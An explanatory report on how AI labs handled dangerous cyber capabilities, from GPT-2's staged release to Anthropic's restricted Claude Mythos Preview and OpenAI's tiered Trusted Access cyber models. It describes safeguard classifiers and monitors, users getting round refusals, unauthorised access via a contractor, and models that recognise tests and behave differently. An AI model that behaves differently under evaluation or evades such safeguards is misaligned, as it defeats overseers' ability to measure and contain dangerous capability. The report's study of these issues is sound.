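# How competing AI labs respond when a dangerous capability becomes known

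## What is at stake when a lab finds that its model is dangerous?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. Sometimes such a company discovers that a new model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems without human help. It then has to decide whom to tell and who may use the model. Competitors who hear of the discovery also have to decide what to do. They now know that the danger is real and that such a model can be built, which is very useful to anyone trying to build one.

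The problem became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave only selected organisations access to it. A milder version of the problem had arisen seven years earlier, with a program that wrote plausible prose.

### The labs and what they compete for

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the top of the field as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, also train large models. China has many more developers, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba,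 ByteDance and dozens of others. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run them, while the American leaders mostly keep theirs on their own servers. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model is conceivable among three companies but unlikely among thirty, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have already copied.

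A lab earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, and the largest labs need revenue to meet their spending commitments. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, against commitments to buy $895 billion and $750 billion of computing power. For smaller firms, the stake is often investors' attention. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the labs are also racing for talent, test scores, artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping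 to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones), though they dislike calling it a race in public.

In what researchers call race dynamics, each competitor's choices about speed and safety depend on what it believes its rivals are doing. The usual worry, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts it, is pressure to deploy a system before anyone has tested it adequately.

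### How a dangerous capability comes to light

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) classes a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. This rule of thumb still serves as a definition. Extreme harm means, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, from deception to weapons acquisition. The two that have mattered most in 2026 are cyber-offence, which is finding and exploiting software flaws, and AI development, which is building further AI systems or greatly speeding up that work.

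The rule concerns what a model could do, so a lab can apply it before any harm occurs. It also covers abilities that nobody intended to create. A model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding mistakes in code, and whoever finds a mistake can fix it or exploit it.

Labs look for dangerous abilities with evaluations. Testers might give a model flawed software, ask for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and count how often the model succeeds. Labs also use red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and change their approach as they learn how the model behaves. Shevlane and colleagues wanted three groups to do this work: the lab's own staff, who have the fullest access; outside researchers; and independent auditors whose judgement feeds into the release decision.

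A positive result from these tests is much stronger evidence than a negative one. A working exploit is hard to dispute, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers had too little time or prompted the model in the wrong way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

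Many labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. The typical commitment takes an if-then form: if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, then the lab will tighten its security, limit deployment and monitor use. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute over it does far more damage once the score is known. According to Bengio and colleagues, 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. That year several labs could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.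 Most of these commitments are voluntary, and in early 2026 there were still few outside checks on whether labs keep them.

Capability disclosure is the moment when people outside a lab learn what its model can do. It may come through an announcement, a leak or an outside test. A lab that announces a capability chooses the date, the wording and the amount of technical detail, but it loses that control in a leak. Some leaks reveal only information about a model. In April 2026, The Decoder's article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* relayed what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about an unreleased model codenamed "Spud". In other cases the model itself leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)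 treats this episode as a warning to anyone planning a gradual release.

Outside tests can establish how a model compares with its rivals, whether or not the developer discusses it. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, jointly examined Moonshot's new Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable than the latest frontier systems at hacking tasks.

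### The choices open to the discoverer and to its rivals

A lab that has confirmed a dangerous capability has roughly six options. They differ mainly in how much competitors learn and how much the lab can undo if it has misjudged.

| Choice | What rivals learn | What the lab can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Everything |
| Tell only governments | Little, if officials keep the secret | Everything except the briefing |
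| Warn the public and withhold the model | That the capability exists, and roughly how strong it is | The model, though not the news |
| Restrict access to selected or verified users | The same, plus whatever those users report | Any user's access |
| Release with safeguards | Whatever they can find out by using the model | General access; the lab can also tighten the safeguards |
| Publish the weights | The model itself | Nothing |

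A lab can combine these or move through them in stages. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a lab that catches the problem early enough could also pause the training run, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

Silence avoids tipping off rivals, which makes it look cautious, but it also leaves the people who would have to defend themselves without warning. Another lab may be a few weeks from the same ability without knowing that it should test for it. Restricting access to the model is an attempt to warn and equip defenders first. Safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks let a lab sell the model widely while limiting the dangerous help it gives. Some of that help still gets through, because determined users find ways around the safeguards.

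Publishing a model's weights differs from a lab's other choices because it cannot be undone. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the government test. Moonshot later published the weights. Kimi K3 was less capable than the leading models, which limits the immediate damage. But AISI had earlier estimated that open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and it warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder.

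A rival that hears of the discovery can speed up its own work, match the restriction, release more widely, or wait. Speeding up makes sense if the news has shown that a line of research works. A lab that matches the restriction can expect to lose little if every other lab does the same, but if one competitor releases more widely, that competitor gains the customers the others have turned away. Waiting is the hardest response to interpret from outside, since a lab that holds back out of caution looks the same as one that has nothing to release yet.

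### GPT-2, 2019

All four responses appeared in the first well-known case. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of coherent prose, but its output was unreliable. OpenAI reported that about half its samples were reasonable when the topic was common in the training data, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

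OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use models like GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, training code and full model weights, and released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but said that withholding it would reduce the number of groups able to publish it first and give the field time to discuss it. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

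Some researchers thought OpenAI was wise to withhold the model, while others called the decision a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld it but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Any lab that warns of a danger and withholds its model is open to the same criticism, because the evidence that would convince sceptics is often what the lab wants to keep back.

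OpenAI then began a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse in between. It released a model with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions, some under a legal agreement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agreement barred partners from passing the model on and gave OpenAI 30 days to review any paper for safety before submission.

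Competitors acted before this process ended. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases, while the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its own generator that was the same size as what was already public. The chipmaker NVIDIA instead trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a replica and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

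In its August update, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size, and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Later that month, two master's students at Brown University released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted code from the Allen Institute's project, rebuilt the training data by following links from the discussion site Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. On most test texts, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's. They said they published it because plenty of others could do the same and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Their release came about six months after OpenAI first demonstrated its model. In 2023, Brown University counted close to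 500,000 downloads of the data a month.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, nine months after announcing it. OpenAI had found that readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public, and it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but when OpenAI monitored public forums, it found people discussing misuse and almost no sign that they had acted on it.

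It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. OpenAI acknowledged that public forums are a poor place to look for state-backed groups. Still, from August onwards anyone could download either the 774-million-parameter model or the Brown replica, and no wave of misuse appeared in the following months. This weakly suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, rather than that withholding it had prevented harm. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, judged at the time that staged release achieved little for work so easy to copy, but might matter as a precedent. It had little influence for several years, as the usual practice became to test a model, add safeguards and release it.

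The comparison with 2026 is imperfect. Two students with donated computing time cannot rebuild a frontier model today, so a lab may gain more by withholding one. But its rivals are companies with very large budgets and strong reasons to try, and the potential harm is more serious than bad prose. How fast do those rivals respond once they know that a capability exists? Why do labs that face much the same danger choose such different terms of access? And does a lab keep its safety commitments when a competitor is already selling the capability it withheld?

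## What did Anthropic disclose about Claude Mythos, and who was allowed to use it?

Anthropic's rivals first heard of Claude Mythos through a leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website were open to anyone who knew how to look for them, including a draft announcement of the model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft, in which Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of similar models. Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software first. After Fortune contacted it, Anthropic closed the data store, blamed human error in configuring its publishing software, and confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a step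 change in capabilities.

The leak exposed documents but not the model itself. Still, twelve days before the official announcement, competitors knew roughly what Anthropic had built and how it planned to release it. Anthropic had a second accidental leak on 31 March, when it published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

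*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites Axios reporting that Anthropic had already warned US officials about the model by about 10 March. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that they discussed how to respond if AI models came to favour attackers.

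### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These were zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, even though automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times.

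Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in its review of the evidence on Mythos that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Suppose a programmer sets aside room for 100 characters and forgets to check whether a user has typed more. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check, while exploiting it means working out what to type so that the extra characters overwrite something important and make the computer do what the attacker wants. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so an attacker may have to combine three or four flaws to get through.

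The two old flaws are weak evidence of danger. The OpenBSD flaw let attackers crash machines, not take them over. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. Their experiment with the Firefox browser is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The target lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so these exploits would not have worked on their own against an ordinary user, but both models faced the same weakened target. Members of the same team wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026)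 that this skill was one of the main reasons for restricting access.

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, gave the model a short paragraph asking it to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and asked a final copy to discard reports that were wrong or trivial. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit one evening and had a working one the next morning.

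After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview had failed to break in from outside. It did find ways for someone with an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which every frontier lab is pursuing. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Axios in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that he expected other developers to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months.

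### The first government test

In April, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

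These exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It completed the attack in three of them, which no model had done before. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

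The simulated network was an easier target than a real one. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's six-step lead over one already on sale also looks less dramatic than the first complete takeover, though the later steps may well be harder.

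But the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Anthropic says the institute had reported by 22 May that Mythos Preview could complete both simulations.

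### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve named launch participants were Anthropic itself; Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, which let them search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software.

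Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access through a separate scheme.

Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, was a participant and could use the restricted model on its own code. Its cloud service was also one of the ways other participants could access the model. Anthropic did not name OpenAI, Meta or xAI as participants. According to Axios, OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for a small set of companies.

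Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. The company had first given the model to an even smaller group, whose feedback persuaded it to launch this way. In the longer term, Anthropic aimed to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

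Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws participants had fixed. Its main report in that period appears to have been the *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, a web-infrastructure company, had alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

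### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing details that would show attackers how to exploit it. As of 7 April, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could describe very few of them.

Anthropic published full explanations of several patched flaws, along with detailed attacks on older ones that maintainers had fixed more than a year before. It also released a 244-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, even though, as *The Deferral Trap* points out, the company did not intend to release the model to the public.

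For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can recover the file from its hash or later produce a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that file on the date it claimed. Until then, the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the file behind it could be empty and that readers would find some of their claims hard to verify.

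The wait has been long because fixing flaws takes much more human effort than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and 97 had been patched, according to its public count as quoted by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), 5,087 flaws found by all its Claude models had been reported and only 629, about one in eight, had been patched. Some maintainers, already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

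### Could outsiders check the claims?

Ten days after the announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, that they had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They pointed out that outsiders did not know how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Those reports covered a small part of the thousands of flaws Anthropic claimed, and a tool that also produces many false reports needs skilled people to sort through them.

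Anthropic reported in its May update that Claude Mythos had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Independent firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. If the same share of the rest were that serious, the total would be nearly 3,900, which would support the original claim of "thousands", even though the model exaggerates how serious its discoveries are.

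Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported that, among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026). He also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed 202. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

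Another objection was that Mythos might not be needed. The security firm AISLE gave small, freely available models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models detected several of them. But AISLE's researchers already knew where to look. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that it leads to a working exploit. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security in June, Schneier still denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

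Even if he is right about finding flaws, the case for restricting Mythos depends mainly on its skill at exploiting them, and the evidence for that skill is stronger. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. The charge that the warning was mostly marketing is harder to test.

### Who chose the defenders?

Anthropic decided more or less alone which organisations got early access. Schneier and Lie agreed that it made sense to start with the largest software vendors, but objected to a private company making "unilateral decisions" about which critical infrastructure to defend first. They worried especially about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. The model was probably worse at handling such unfamiliar code, but an attacker who knew the field could compensate for that. Schneier and Lie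 argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and called for independent audits and funded access for academics.

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* pointed out that schools, hospitals and utilities often can't afford good defences or rely on old systems for which no patches exist. It also noted that most participants were American, and that European governments were asking why a private US company should make decisions that affected their national security.

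Anthropic answered that the participants' software makes up a very large share of what attackers can target, so fixing it protects the many other organisations that rely on it. This argument assumes that organisations install updates promptly, so it is much less persuasive for a hospital whose equipment no longer receives them. Anthropic also advised organisations without access to start with public models, which could already find many flaws. It said that briefing the US government had been a priority from the start, and suggested that an independent body combining companies and public agencies might eventually take over the work. Just Security reported that the US administration was resisting a plan to admit 70 more participants. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

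Participants had also signed confidentiality agreements, which could have stopped one company from warning another about a flaw they shared. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should stop anyone from passing on an urgent warning. Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Anthropic explained that the participants had originally asked for confidentiality.

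### Unauthorised users on the first day

On the day Mythos Preview was announced, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord began using it without permission, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was online. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published.

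Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) that Anthropic had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He also assumed, without offering evidence, that China had got in. His first point is stronger, and it makes the demands for wider access harder to meet. Every hospital supplier or university laboratory that Anthropic admits can fix flaws that the large vendors would miss, but it also adds accounts and contractors through which an outsider might reach the model.

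## How did OpenAI respond in the month that followed?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI already had a programme that gave verified users more help with security work. Between 7 April and 7 May 2026, OpenAI expanded the programme, introduced two models that refused fewer security requests, and made its most capable model, GPT-5.5, generally available. Some of this had begun before Anthropic's announcement, so the dates alone don't show how much was a reaction.

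### From February to May

OpenAI launched the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February together with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called the model the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, but it added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that one of them rerouted suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2.

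Such filters also catch honest security workers, because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may plan to fix the code or break into it. Under the programme, people could verify their identity and keep working. Security teams that wanted a model with fewer restrictions could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group.

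OpenAI planned to use this programme to release its own Mythos-like model to a few companies, according to the Axios report of 7 April, which relied on one unnamed source. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a cybersecurity product.

On 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to accept more security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company also said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the model to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and found the announcement "difficult to follow".

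On 16 April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participating companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so some of the largest defenders could work with both labs. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British and American government institutes for testing, but SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that US agencies could not yet use it in their own work.

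On 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) said the API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software, required different safeguards. OpenAI opened the API the next day, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, less than a quarter of Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview. A week later, Willison noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already buy it.

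The source who spoke to Axios was about half right. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, but had built it on a model much less capable than Mythos. OpenAI put the model that resembled Mythos on general sale.

Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 30 April, in a post quoted by Neowin, and promised it to "critical cyber defenders" within days. A limited preview began on 7 May.

### Fewer refusals, much the same ability

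OpenAI mainly changed which requests its two Cyber models would refuse. A model that is able to write an exploit may still decline because its developer trained it to. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate security questions. OpenAI also advertised one new ability in GPT-5.4-Cyber, analysing compiled programs without their source code, which defenders need to inspect suspected malware.

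OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not significantly more capable, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The company did not expect the new model to outscore GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test, and still recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to most security teams. Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) that a June update made GPT-5.5-Cyber both more permissive and more capable.

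In May, the model that OpenAI sold to everyone was already capable of most of what vetted users could do with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trained refusals, filters and monitoring kept ordinary customers from using those capabilities.

### What each level of access allowed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the filters worked. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which compared each answer with a list of threats and blocked any answer it judged high-risk. For customers outside Trusted Access, OpenAI also blocked help with large automated searches for flaws and with combining several flaws into one attack. If an account set off the monitors repeatedly, OpenAI might review it, limit it, invite its owner to apply for Trusted Access, or ban it.

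By 7 May there were three levels of access. OpenAI illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

- **GPT-5.5 by default** declined to write an exploit for the flaw. It offered safer help, such as a scanner to check whether a system was vulnerable.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** wrote a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to attack a live website.
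- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** prepared the attack on the live website as well, after testing it on a practice target.

The request in the last example names a website but includes no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. At that level, protection depends mostly on which users OpenAI has admitted and what its monitors detect.

The middle level was meant for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware, ranking flaws by urgency and checking that a patch works. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for penetration testers and red teams, who break into systems with the owner's agreement. OpenAI said that even with Trusted Access, its safeguards would block stealing credentials, hiding inside a system, maintaining access to it, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

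Individuals applied by submitting a photo of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed. Organisations applied through an OpenAI representative. In June OpenAI told applicants that it might ask about their security work and intended uses, that approval was not automatic, and that buying a contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Users could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and could not pass their access on to customers. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing.

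OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who did not let it retain their data, or who reached its models through another company's platform. In those cases it was less able to see who was using the model and why.

As its models improved, OpenAI made the programme's top level stricter and moved some way towards Anthropic's practice of admitting selected organisations. In August it divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, and they needed a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Only organisations with Red approval got fewer refusals of security requests from OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and they needed a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

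### OpenAI's case for wide access

In April OpenAI set out three principles: to make defensive tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse, to adjust its safeguards as it learned from careful releases, and to support defenders with grants and free tools. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it planned to use clear criteria and increasingly automated identity checks to give legitimate defenders of any size access to its tools.

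In a nine-page action plan published the same month, OpenAI argued against limiting advanced models to a small group of approved organisations. According to TechInformed, OpenAI planned to extend the programme to federal, state and local governments and to smaller operators of critical infrastructure. Critics of Project Glasswing had complained that it excluded such organisations.

OpenAI kept some control over who got access, despite rejecting central choice. It wrote the criteria, and one of them, the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", is hard to judge objectively. By November OpenAI was telling rejected individuals that its support staff could not overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Still, a small hospital's security team could apply without waiting for a lab to decide that its software was important.

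Nine days before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI also argued that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough to justify releasing its current models broadly. It expected versions of the same safeguards to be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models, though models trained to be more permissive would need tighter control. One reason it gave for acting early, rather than waiting for a single future threshold, was that people were already getting stronger results from existing models by giving them better tools and more computing time.

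The decision to sell GPT-5.5 also rested on how dangerous OpenAI judged it to be. The company rated the model "High" for cybersecurity rather than "Critical", which includes models that can create working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tested for this by running GPT-5.5 for days on widely used software, including browsers. The model found credible flaws and some ways to begin exploiting them, but never completed a full attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue. The test doesn't rule out that the model would get further if a skilled person chose the leads.

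### The two designs side by side

*Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (Williams, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's release to a small group under close oversight with OpenAI's release to a much larger pool of vetted users. The comparison dates from 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out, and covers only GPT-5.4-Cyber on OpenAI's side. The general release of GPT-5.5 widened the difference between the two labs.

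| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab restricted | The model, Claude Mythos Preview | Permission to make riskier requests, and the two Cyber models |
| Who chose the users | Anthropic, mostly by selecting organisations; open-source maintainers could apply | OpenAI, from people and organisations that applied |
| How many | About 50 organisations at first, and about 150 more from June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned for Trusted Access; a smaller group for the Cyber models |
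| By what test | Whether they built or maintained critical software | Identity checks for individuals; a review of the organisation and its intended work for teams |
| What the public could use | Less capable Claude models | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |

The difference in the top row matters most for security. To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to gain access to it, which the Discord group did through a contractor's access, whereas an outsider could buy a subscription to GPT-5.5 and then try to get past its safeguards. OpenAI could watch for such attempts and close the accounts, but it had to do so across far more users.

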